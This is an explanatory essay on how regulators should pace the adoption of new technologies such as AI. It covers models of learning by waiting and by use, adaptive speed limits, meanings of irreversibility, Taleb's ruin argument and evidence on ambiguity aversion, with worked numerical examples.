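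Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with an example in which μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, started at 20 percent, and the expected wait for a disaster, if one was coming, was 20 years. Half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improved by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one took about 40 years if it improved by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improved by 3.8 percent. After 40 years without a disaster, μ would have fallen to about 3 percent.

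A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power. At the assumed discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times its current annual size, compared with about 500 times for one that grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits grow just as fast, but a short delay gives up little of them, as with the bad news principle.

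*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024; journal version 2025) replaces learning over time with learning by use. In its two-period model, adoption brings a benefit b per unit and, if the technology is harmful, damage d per unit, with d greater than b. The harm becomes known during the first period with a probability equal to the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so nothing is learned without adoption.

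If people can reverse adoption, learning by use favours adopting faster. Full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where μ is again the probability of harm and δ is now the weight on the second period. Take b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.3. The first period loses 0.2 on average, so a planner who ignored learning would refuse. But the first period also reveals whether to continue, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so full adoption is worth 0.43. The planner is willing to lose money at first to find out.

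If people cannot reverse adoption, the effect of learning on early adoption depends on what the planner would have done without learning. An optimist, who expects the benefits to exceed the damage, adopts less at first, so that part of the economy can still stay out if harm appears. A pessimist may adopt a little to find out whether to adopt more. Gans also considered "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm at a fixed rate without adoption, and got results like those of Acemoglu and Lensman. Lab learning makes an optimist slow down if adoption is irreversible, and does not change early adoption if it is reversible.

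Gans thought that lab tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it. A test might show that AI makes school assessment harder without showing that students also find new ways to learn over time. He did not try to establish whether testing or use teaches us more about AI in general.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles offer a third arrangement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer first tries a system in a sandbox, a controlled trial with limited exposure, and the decision on release comes afterwards. As Gans describes their model, the trial produces evidence without real adoption, and keeping it as small as possible limits the losses. In the example, this is a pilot so small that it causes almost no loss but still reveals everything, so the value of the whole plan comes close to 9, the same as waiting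 for research. This requires a trial that is small, safe and informative at once, and a small AI trial may well miss harms that appear only when many people use a system.

### A speed limit when both kinds of learning operate

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning by use and learning by waiting together. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale it back down. Both larger scale and more time produce information, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a long wait at small scale nor a quick expansion would reveal it.

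Another difficulty for the regulator is that the firm's interests may differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the technology is either good or bad, and that the firm and regulator start with the same beliefs about which it is. The regulator's payoff rises with scale if the technology is good and falls with scale if it is bad. The firm's payoff is a convex function of the regulator's, so the firm gives more weight to gains relative to losses than the regulator does. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator does not know how the firm learns.

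The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may stay below the cap without paying anything, and the cap changes as evidence accumulates through use and the passage of time. In the example, if a one-tenth-scale pilot is the smallest that provides useful evidence, and does one-tenth of the harm of full-scale use, the cap would be one-tenth of full scale in the first period. It would rise to full scale in the second only if the technology proved harmless.

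Theorem 1 states that no other system of taxes, caps or penalties guarantees the regulator a higher expected payoff in the worst case. The worst case covers every way the firm might learn, and the result still holds if it also covers every preference the model allows the firm. If the firm knew no more than the regulator, the regulator could not do better than making every decision itself, so no system can guarantee more than the payoff from doing that. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that the regulator never does worse than this under the cap. A firm goes slower than the cap because it has learned something discouraging or wants to keep its options open, and the regulator, which cares relatively more about losses, gains at least as much from the slower pace as the firm does.

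Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator would stick to the policy. If the firm can choose from only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that offers the guarantee of Theorem 1 for all the firm's possible preferences. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no change to the rest of it would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Other policies with the same guarantee must have the same cap, though they can add payments below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator would later have reason to change those payments.

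The worst case in these theorems concerns the firm. The regulator still assigns a single probability to the technology being harmful, so the theorems do not show how it should act when the evidence leaves that probability open. They also establish the form of the policy but not its strictness. Depending on how information arrives, the cap may hardly restrict the firm, or it may hold use of the technology near zero for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

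Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also assumes that no firm bears most of the harm while capturing only a small part of the gains. Such a firm would scale up too slowly, and a cap cannot make it go faster. The assumption seems reasonable for a company that can sell a risky product and leave others to bear most of the damage, but less so for a developer of vaccines.

Their model also allows a reason to wait other than gaining information. A technology can become safer over time if researchers find ways to reduce the harm or governments write better rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent this by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, which may be slower at large scale, and they report that both theorems still hold. A regulator may therefore have reason to slow a technology whose risks it already knows exactly. The same reason would apply to an old technology whose risks people were still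 learning to reduce.

### Why the models disagree

In the example with L at 100, waiting is best if learning comes with time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and full deployment is best if learning requires full-scale use. A pilot at one-tenth scale that reveals everything does almost as well as waiting for research, so the case for sandboxes is strong when small trials are informative. Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid choosing between these assumptions, but a regulator setting their cap still has to estimate how much it would learn from use and how much from time.

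Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk, and say they assumed otherwise mostly for simplicity. So the models do not really contradict one another. Gans's result is a reason to deploy quickly only if laboratory research would not answer the question, and Acemoglu and Lensman's is a reason to wait only if it would.

Reversibility and the harm that a small amount of use can do each explain part of the remaining difference. In Gans's model the damage is proportional to adoption, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's it adds up across adopting sectors, so in both a small start risks only a small loss. Koh and Sanguanmoo require only that the harm grow with scale, which allows for a very dangerous first step. If the first release of a technology could trigger the whole harm, a trial is not a low-risk way to learn, and the regulator has to rely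 on what it can learn without using the technology.

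## What makes an outcome irreversible

The argument for waiting depends on steps that people cannot undo, or can undo only at great cost. But as Sunstein (2008) pointed out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get the afternoon back, and if a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody can ever use the oil in those years. Both the harm a technology does and the benefits lost by delaying it are irreversible in this sense, so irreversibility is not a reason for caution unless it is defined more narrowly.

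### Three narrower meanings

Some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth or of a tiny forest with no wildlife, do not call for special precautions, so permanence alone is not enough. When permanence does matter, it often just makes the harm larger, and L already includes that increase.

Sunstein proposed two meanings of irreversibility that go beyond the size of the harm, one of which is the loss of flexibility. A firm cannot recover the money it spends on an advertising campaign, but it can resell bonds it has bought. Taking a step that is irreversible in this sense means losing the net value of waiting. Sunstein wrote that it is worth paying an "irreversibility premium" to avoid such a step, and that the size of the premium depends on the details.

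Reversibility is a matter of degree. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, described lakes in which nutrients from sewage have fed a heavy growth of algae. Diverting the sewage does not simply reverse the decline, because the algae sink and recycle the nutrients. The trout may recover after many years if the authorities act early, but if they act late, another fish may have permanently replaced the trout. Fisher and Hanemann treated irreversible damage as the extreme case of slow recovery, in which the delay is infinite or at least longer than the planning period.

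Whether a new technology deserves a stricter limit can depend on how irreversible the loss is. In the example with a 0.1 chance of harm, the regulator had no reason to wait if withdrawing the technology in time would avoid the whole loss. Suppose instead that a share k of the loss L remains after withdrawal. Deploying now is worth 18 − 0.1kL and waiting is worth 9, so the limit on L is 90/k. If k is 1, the limit is 90, as before. If k is one half, the limit is 180, the same as for the old technology, whose accidents come without warning. If k is one quarter, the limit is 360, which is looser than the limit for the old technology.

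Some inflexibility comes from people rather than nature. American agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before they commit to it. Sunstein recounts a 1989 case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, reasoned that skipping the study is itself a harm that may justify a court order to stop work, because officials rarely tear down what they have nearly finished. The agency could still reverse its decision at that stage, but it probably won't.

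Sunstein's other meaning, which he took from environmental ethics, is the loss of something irreplaceable. A wild river may be valuable partly for its origins and history, so an artificial channel carrying the same water would not replace it. He argued that nobody values a species in the way they value money, so an official should not dismiss its loss as one more cost. He did not claim that a species is infinitely valuable, since people pay a limited amount to protect one and officials cannot avoid putting at least an implicit price on it when they choose. He conceded that this view is hard to turn into a rule. It also gives little support to a novelty premium, because a species wiped out by a well-understood technology is just as irreplaceable as one wiped out by a new technology.

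Neither meaning fully covers an outcome that ends all later choice and learning, such as human extinction. A regulator that has lost one option still has others and can learn from the mistake, but extinction removes the value of every future decision, including those unrelated to the technology. Trial and error also fails, because a pilot is useful only if someone survives its failure. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) used the insurers' word "ruin" for outcomes that allow no recovery, and compared them to a gambler losing his whole fortune and being unable to return to the game.

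### Five cases

| Case | What people cannot undo | Cost of undoing what they can | Meaning that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dam | The valley as it was, and the years under water | Money and years to remove the dam, with no guarantee that the fish return | Lost flexibility; also irreplaceable if the valley was unique |
| An extinct species | The extinction | No sum is enough | Irreplaceable; also lost flexibility over its possible uses |
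| A released self-spreading organism | The release | Rises as it spreads, perhaps beyond any budget | Lost flexibility; the end of choice only if the harm could be total |
| A death | The death | No sum is enough | Irreplaceable; the end of choice for that person only |
| A sunk investment | The part of the price that resale does not recover | Exactly that part | Lost flexibility |

Whether a dam causes an irreversible loss depends largely on how the loss is described. Removing the dam can restore the water flow but not an ancient valley. Both of Sunstein's meanings can apply at once to the loss of a species. If the wild corn relative in Jalisco had gone extinct, breeders would have lost a possible new crop, which Fisher and Hanemann could price. The world would also have lost a kind of plant, which they did not try to price.

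An irreversible act does not always cause irreversible harm. Nobody can recall a self-spreading organism once it is released, but it may turn out to be harmless. The release still matters because it removes the regulator's ability to respond if the organism proves harmful. Publishing the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the same effect.

Death is the most serious permanent harm that regulators routinely deal with, but a society can still change its rules after some of its members die. Sunk investments are the mildest kind of irreversible outcome, and economists based their definition of irreversibility on them.

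### Irreversible costs of restraint

Precautions can also be irreversible, because they can require investments that cannot be undone. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied pollutants that accumulate. He found that a society that expects to learn more has a reason to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, and an opposing reason to invest less in pollution controls, in case the money turns out to be wasted.

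Sunstein made the same point about climate change. The judge Richard Posner had argued that cutting emissions now buys an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Sunstein agreed that the concern was important, but noted that the cuts also require investments that can't be recovered, and that a country that gives up coal may build nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks. He still thought that the permanent losses from warming justified those from larger cuts, but he reached that conclusion by comparing the two, since irreversibility alone could not have settled the question.

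American courts went through a similar change. For years some appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable, so they tended to halt projects that had broken environmental law. They made an exception when halting the project would also do irreparable harm, for example when closing a logging road would stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through a forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides. But it added that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom repair it, so when such injury is likely, the balance will usually favour stopping the project.

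Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper gives a general way to combine the two sides. The analyst works out how much future information would be worth if the regulator restrained the activity now, and how much if the regulator did not. Subtracting the second value from the first gives the correction to an analysis that ignores learning. A positive correction strengthens the case for restraint, and a negative one weakens it.

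Suppose that a substance already in use has an even chance of being harmful, and that if it is, it will do 20 of damage in the second period. Controls cost 8 and prevent the damage, and scientists will settle the question at the end of the first period. The correction then depends on which steps the regulator can take back:

| | Controls started later would still prevent the damage | Controls work only if started now |
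|---|---|---|
| **Cost of controls is sunk at the start** | 4 against controls now | 0 |
| **Regulator can cancel controls before paying** | 0 | 4 in favour of controls now |

In the top left case, controls started now cost 8 whatever the scientists find. A regulator that waits will pay the 8 only if the substance is harmful, so its expected cost is 4. Without the prospect of news it would have paid the 8 anyway, because the expected damage is 10, so the information is worth 4 to a regulator that has waited and nothing to one that has already paid. In the bottom right case, a regulator that has started controls can cancel them if the substance proves harmless, which saves 4 on average, while one that has waited cannot use the news. If both steps are irreversible, or neither is, the prospect of learning favours neither starting controls nor waiting. The argument for delaying a technology therefore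 has to show both that its harm would be permanent and that restraint would be easier to reverse.

People who die while a beneficial technology is delayed are an irreversible loss of a different kind, because they cannot be replaced. In the example, preventing these deaths is part of the first-period benefit that waiting gives up, so the calculation counts them as long as the regulator values them as highly as deaths that the technology might cause. If preventing them raises the first-period benefit from 10 to 20, deploying now is worth 27 − 0.1L, and the limit for the new technology rises from 90 to 180. The old technology's limit would then be 270, so some premium remains. A rule that gives special weight only to permanent harm from the technology leaves these deaths out. Sunstein observed that the burden of keeping options open may also fall on those least able to bear it, since poor countries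 probably stand to gain most from genetic engineering.

### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues thought that ordinary weighing of this kind is right for most risks and wrong for risks of ruin. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some activities carry a chance, perhaps a tiny one, of a total loss that allows no recovery.
2. If it is reasonable to take such a chance once, it is reasonable to take it again, and a society that keeps taking it is almost certain to be ruined.
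3. Ruin lasts for ever, so its cost is infinite, and an infinite cost at any probability above zero outweighs every finite gain.
4. So a society should not trade a chance of ruin against benefits. It should refuse the activity unless those proposing it can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

The arithmetic behind the second step is simple. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance that at least one of n exposures brings it is

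1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible outcome, the chance of at least one such outcome is about 10 percent after 100 exposures, 63 percent after 1,000, and more than 99 percent after 5,000. Someone who judged each exposure separately would see the same small risk every time.

Repeated small risks add up to a large chance of ruin only if the risk does not shrink quickly. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, starting at 1 in 1,000, the total chance of ruin would stay below 0.2 percent however many exposures there were. Each exposure must also bring a new chance of ruin. This is true of a technology that could have an accident on any use, but not of a design that is either ruinous or harmless. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a design is ruinous, and the first use would reveal it, then using it a thousand times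 leaves the total chance at 1 in 1,000. Accumulation is therefore a reason to worry about old technologies with steady accident rates, and about a society that adopts one untested technology after another. It does not show that any single new technology deserves a stricter limit than an old one with the same estimated chance of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues treated novelty as a source of uncertainty. They argued that the less people understand a system, the wider the range of possible outcomes and the larger the chance that ruin is among them, whereas nature has survived trillions of small variations. That is a reason for a regulator to raise its best estimate of the chance of ruin from a new technology, not to add a premium to that estimate. An old technology's record may also show less than it seems to. A technology with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each year would get through fifty years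 without ruin about 95% of the time. Taleb and colleagues similarly argued that surviving a game of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

The argument for a ban depends mostly on the claim that ruin is an infinite loss. The fact that repeated small risks add up cannot support a ban by itself, since any steady background risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, already makes ruin certain in the long run. A society can, however, affect how soon ruin comes. Suppose a society gains 10 a year and faces a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. It can expect to last 10,000 years, so its future is worth 100,000. A one-off 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin reduces the value of that future by 100, or ten years' income, and a gain larger than that would justify it. Taking the same chance every year would cut the expected future to about 900 years, and would be worthwhile only if annual income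 rose elevenfold, to 110. The gain required is large but finite. One reader of Gelman (2015), a blog post in which the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the argument with some sympathy, similarly objected that ruin stops utility from growing but does not make it infinitely negative.

If the future has no background risk and nobody discounts it, its value is unbounded, and the infinite cost follows. But Taleb and colleagues did not hold to the premise consistently. They wrote that in some domains a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not much of a worry, yet an infinite cost would make both probabilities unacceptable. They also called a harm infinite if it extends to all future times, which would make the permanent loss of a single beach infinitely bad. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, accepted near-zero tolerance for the destruction of civilisation but objected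 to treating every permanent harm, however small, as infinite.

Someone who accepts the rule still has to decide which activities it covers. Taleb and colleagues applied it to genetically modified crops, arguing that the crops' genes can spread to wild plants and that modified varieties already made up almost 90 percent of American corn in 2014. They exempted small quantities of nuclear power, on the grounds that its accidents are local and well studied, and vaccines, which they said posed no systemic risk. The risk writer David Ropeik, in an essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, replied that none of the studies they cited about modified crops pointed to ruin on the scale their rule requires.

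"The Precautionary Principle," by Nassim Taleb and others, answers objections from biologists by arguing that nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette. Andrew Gelman's readers pointed out that someone who wants to know whether a particular wheel is fair should ask how it was made. This seems right, because the precautionary rule depends on factual questions about how far a harm could spread and whether it could be total. Evidence that a crop is connected to every ecosystem shows how far a harm would travel, but not that the crop does any harm. Gelman defended a more modest version of the rule. He was wary of arguments about the burden of proof, but thought that risks that would strike everyone together deserve different treatment from risks such as car crashes, which strike people separately. His argument supports greater caution about correlated losses, whether the technology is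 old or new.

A rule against technologies that risk ruin gives no answer if refusing them also risks ruin. A post on The NESS describes a hypothetical energy experiment with a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, and a good chance of providing cheap, clean power that would reduce other dangers. The post favors taking the risk. Another post republished by Genetic Literacy Project compares the ruin argument to an experiment without a control group, because the argument assumes that going without genetically modified crops is safer.

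Taleb and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine. They answered that hunger comes from bad policy and has simpler remedies, such as burning less American corn as ethanol, and that new interventions against one threat tend to create others. The first answer may be right about famine, but it does not cover dangers that have no simpler remedy. The second is a generalisation that would need checking for each intervention.

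If both choices carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected losses, which can't be compared. A regulator that wants only to avoid ruin should then choose whichever makes ruin less likely overall. Suppose the background risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a new technology has a one-off 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin but would otherwise halve the background risk. After about 20 years, the total chance of ruin is lower with the technology than without it. The regulator might still do better to delay adoption. Each year of delay adds 1 in 20,000 to the chance of ruin, so delay is worthwhile as long as a year of research would cut the technology's own risk by more than that.

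## Dislike of unknown odds

All the calculations so far have used a single probability of harm, even when the regulator had little confidence in it. But many people are ambiguity averse, meaning they dislike unknown odds. A regulator that shares this dislike would apply a novelty premium even if it had to decide once and expected no further information.

### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence for this preference comes from two thought experiments that the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In one of them, Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in a ratio the player does not know, and Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. The player names a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Keynes had described almost the same two urns forty years earlier, but without a prize.

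Most people say they don't mind whether they bet on red or black, whichever urn they draw from. But most would rather draw from Urn II than Urn I, whether they have to bet on red or on black. Suppose they assign a probability r to drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for the red bet means that r is below one half. Preferring Urn II for the black bet means that 1 − r is below one half, so r is above one half. No number satisfies both conditions. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the bets can differ only in the chance of winning.

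In the other experiment, a single urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. The player compares bet I with bet II, and then bet III with bet IV:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

(There are 60 black and yellow balls together.)

People very often choose I over II and IV over III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. The first choice implies that r > b. The second implies that b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first. The two pairs of bets differ only in the payment for yellow, which is $0 in I and II and $100 in III and IV. Since that payment is the same for both bets in a pair, it should not affect a choice between red and black. This requirement is the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms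 from which the statistician Leonard Savage had proved that a rational person acts as if every event had a probability.

Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, by asking people what they would do, and did not claim to have run an experiment. He was more interested in how people responded when he pointed out the contradiction. Some changed their answers, but others, including Savage himself, wanted to keep them. Many people still preferred Urn II when it held 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones, so they were not just breaking a tie. Their reluctance to draw from Urn I shrank a little, but did not disappear, after they saw two balls drawn from it, one of each colour.

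Knight had expected someone betting on an urn with an unknown mix of colors to act as though the chances were equal. The typical respondent treats red and black in Urn I as equally good bets, but treats both as worse than a bet with a known even chance.

### The worst-case rule

Economists have since proposed several formulas that fit these choices. One of the most widely used comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. It replaces the single probability with a set of them:

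V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here f is an option, which gives an outcome for each way the world might be, and u is the utility of each outcome. C is the set of probability distributions that the person takes into account, and E_P is the average under a distribution P in C. The person calculates the option's expected utility under every distribution in C and judges the option by the lowest result.

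If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, a bet on Urn II is worth one half. If C contains every possible mixture of balls, a bet on either colour from Urn I is worth 0, because the urn may contain no balls of that colour. In the three-colour urn, bets I to IV are worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which gives the usual choices of I over II and IV over III.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person behaves this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. Most are standard, such as being able to rank all the options consistently. One that is not standard is uncertainty aversion, which requires someone who is indifferent between two bets to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, someone indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Urn I must like tossing a coin to choose the colour at least as much as either bet.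 The coin toss gives an exactly even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Another condition weakens the usual independence axiom, requiring only that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference between them.

In the technology example, deploying is worth 20(1 − p) − pL when the probability of harm is p, and the old technology's limit is still 180. For the new technology, suppose that the best estimate is again 0.1 but the evidence allows anything from 0.05 to 0.15. The least favourable probability for deployment is 0.15, which makes deploying worth

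20 × 0.85 − 0.15L = 17 − 0.15L

This is zero when L is about 113, so the new technology's limit is about 113 and the old one's is about 1.6 times as high. The limit depends on how wide the range is:

| Range around a best estimate of 0.1 | Limit on L |
|---|---|
| exactly 0.1 | 180 |
| 0.09 to 0.11 | 162 |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | 147 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 113 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 80 |

Unlike the premium for waiting, this one does not depend on the prospect of learning more. A regulator that was certain it would never know more would still set the limit at 113. If evidence narrows the range around 0.1, the limit rises back towards 180, however it was found. But a narrower range can also lower the limit. If research showed that the probability was between 0.14 and 0.16, the limit would fall to 105, because the harm had turned out to be more likely.

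In this one decision, a regulator using the worst-case rule acts like one whose best estimate of the probability of harm is 0.15. The two would differ on a bet that gains from harm, such as shares in a clean-up equipment company that will profit only if the technology proves harmful. Someone who thought the probability was 0.15 would use that figure to value the shares, while someone using the worst-case rule would use 0.05, because a low probability of harm is the worst case for the shares. Ellsberg called this conservatism rather than pessimism, since the person does not expect the worst.

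The formula does not include a rule for choosing C. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the set from a person's preferences, so it need not match what the evidence allows. If one regulator uses 0.05 to 0.15 and another uses 0 to 0.2, the second may have seen weaker evidence or be more cautious about the same evidence. The limit of 113 therefore depends on treating the range as a description of the evidence and then applying the most cautious attitude the model allows.

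### Softer rules

The worst-case rule ignores everything in the range except its least favourable end. A common way to soften it builds on a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who had suggested judging an option by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. Applied to expected utilities instead of payoffs, this gives

V(f) = α × (min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]) + (1 − α) × (max over P in C of E_P[u(f)])

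where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. With α at 1, this is the worst-case rule, and the limit is 113. With α at three quarters the limit is 140, and at one half it is 180, so the premium has gone. At one quarter the limit is 247, and the new technology gets the looser treatment.

With even weights, the premium is zero only because the best estimate, 0.1, is the middle of the range. If the evidence allowed anything from 0.05 to 0.25 but the best estimate was still 0.1, the regulator who uses even weights would act as if the probability were 0.15 and set the limit at 113. Ranges for rare harms are often lopsided like this, because a probability near zero has much more room to rise than to fall.

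Ellsberg himself proposed weighing the worst case against the best estimate. His rule gives each option a score of

ρ × (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value in the range)

where ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate. A regulator with complete confidence sets the limit at 180, one with no confidence sets it at 113, and one with ρ at one half sets it at 140. Unlike the rule that mixes worst and best, this one can never make the new technology's limit looser than the old one's.

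He noticed that his rule would favour existing practice, possibly even when its risk is high, because people usually know the odds of familiar activities, or think they do, while the odds of an innovation are more obviously uncertain. He also warned that people may deceive themselves about the familiar odds by ignoring some treacherous possibility.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, took into account every probability in the range and not just the ends. Their formula is

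V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

Here π is one of the probability distributions that might be correct, and E_π[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if it is. The function φ converts this expected utility into a score. The weights μ are how likely the person thinks each π is to be correct, and E_μ averages the scores using those weights. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning it rises less and less steeply, the person dislikes being unsure about the expected utility, just as a concave u makes someone dislike risk.

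For the new technology, suppose the regulator thinks that the accident rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. Deploying then has an expected value of 19 − 0.05L or 17 − 0.15L, depending on which rate is correct. A convenient concave function is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more ambiguity aversion. A regulator with a at 0.1, for example, would treat a deployment whose expected value was equally likely to be 10 or −10 as if it were a sure loss of 4.3. The regulator's limit is about 175 with a at 0.01, 148 with a at 0.1, and 118 with a at 1. As a increases indefinitely, the limit approaches 113, the limit under the worst-case rule, because that rule is Klibanoff and colleagues' formula with infinite ambiguity aversion.

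This model separates what the regulator believes (μ) from how much it dislikes unknown odds (φ). Two officials who disagree about a limit can therefore work out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be. But the regulator has to put weights on the possible accident rates, and for a technology that nobody has used, it may have no better basis for those weights than it had for the single probability.

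### How people choose in experiments

Ellsberg's examples all involve a moderate chance of winning money, while a regulator is usually worried about a small chance of a loss. The difference matters because people's attitudes to unknown odds seem to change with both the size of the chance and the kind of outcome. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review of the experimental literature, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), found mixed results on what strengthens or weakens these attitudes, the psychology behind them and whether they predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

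Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, summarised the pattern in earlier studies as follows:

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate chance** | people avoid unknown odds | people seek unknown odds |
| **Small chance** | people seek unknown odds | people avoid unknown odds |

If this pattern holds, people do avoid unknown odds when they face a small chance of a loss, which is the case most like a dangerous technology. It would also explain why we can learn little from a single urn experiment. Some of the earlier studies found that people treated an unknown chance with a best estimate of 0.5 as if it were a known chance of about 0.3, and one with a best estimate of 0.1 as if it were about 0.2. They seemed to exaggerate small unknown chances, which makes a prize more attractive and a loss more frightening. A regulator that likewise treated an estimated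 0.1 chance of harm as 0.2 would set the limit at 80.

Kocher and colleagues tested the four cases with a single method, because earlier studies had used different ones. Each of the more than 500 participants started with €20 and faced only one kind of bet. They picked a colour before hearing anything about the task, then chose between a bag with a known number of winning or losing chips and a bag of 100 chips in an unknown mix of colours. Because they had picked the colour first, they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had rigged the unknown bag against them. They then made nine more choices in which the known odds gradually changed, to show how strong their preference was. The bet was either a gain or loss of €20, with a best-estimate probability of 0.5 or 0.1, or a mixed bet that would win or lose €10.

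They found the usual aversion to unknown odds only for a moderate chance of a gain. With losses or small chances, people were either indifferent or preferred the unknown odds. They also found no general aversion in one of the mixed bets, which gave a 0.9 chance of winning €10 and a 0.1 chance of losing €10. This bet is quite close to the technology example, but the losses were small and came out of money that the participants had just been given. The results are good evidence that not everyone dislikes ambiguity, but much weaker evidence about how people would feel about an unknown chance of a disaster.

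Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, measured attitudes in a broad population sample in six waves, using questions about financial markets and climate change. Ambiguity aversion varied widely between people, but each person's attitude was stable over time and much the same for both topics. A regulator that wanted to reflect the public's attitude to unknown odds would therefore find that people have real attitudes but do not share a single one.

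Officials might be different, since they have experience with uncertain forecasts and spend other people's money. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested this at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries. Of these, 43 were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others worked for non-governmental organisations or were researchers. Each interview lasted about 15 minutes. The participants bet on the colour of a ball, with €50 for a correct answer, and the interviewers told them that one in every 50 would play for real money. They compared an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls with each of three others:

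- an urn that was all red or all black, depending on the toss of a fair coin
- an urn of unknown contents, which one expert said was all red and another, equally well regarded, said was all black
- an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, as in Ellsberg's Urn I

The coin-toss urn tested whether people dislike Ellsberg's unknown urn because they are bad at combining probabilities. Its overall chance of giving a red ball is one half, so someone who avoids it probably has that weakness. Berger and Bosetti found that the policymakers were generally averse to ambiguity and that this did not necessarily come from failing to combine probabilities. Participants' country of origin and skill with numbers affected how they treated the coin-toss urn, but not how they treated unknown odds. A laboratory experiment with 189 students gave broadly similar results.

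So the officials who negotiate climate policy seem to have the preference that this kind of novelty premium requires, and it doesn't seem to be just an arithmetic error. But the experiment used an even chance of a gain, the one case where Kocher and colleagues also found aversion, so it doesn't show how the same officials would treat an unknown one-in-ten chance of a loss. Berger and Bosetti also acknowledged that there is relatively little evidence that choices between urns predict choices outside the laboratory.

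### Insurers and unknown odds

Insurers price uncertain losses every day, so their behaviour might be a better guide. Berger and Bosetti credit Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), among others, with finding ambiguity aversion in managers and in actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurers' risks. An ambiguity-averse actuary would ask a higher premium for an unknown risk than for a known risk with the same best estimate. But an insurer that isn't averse to ambiguity may still charge more for other reasons.

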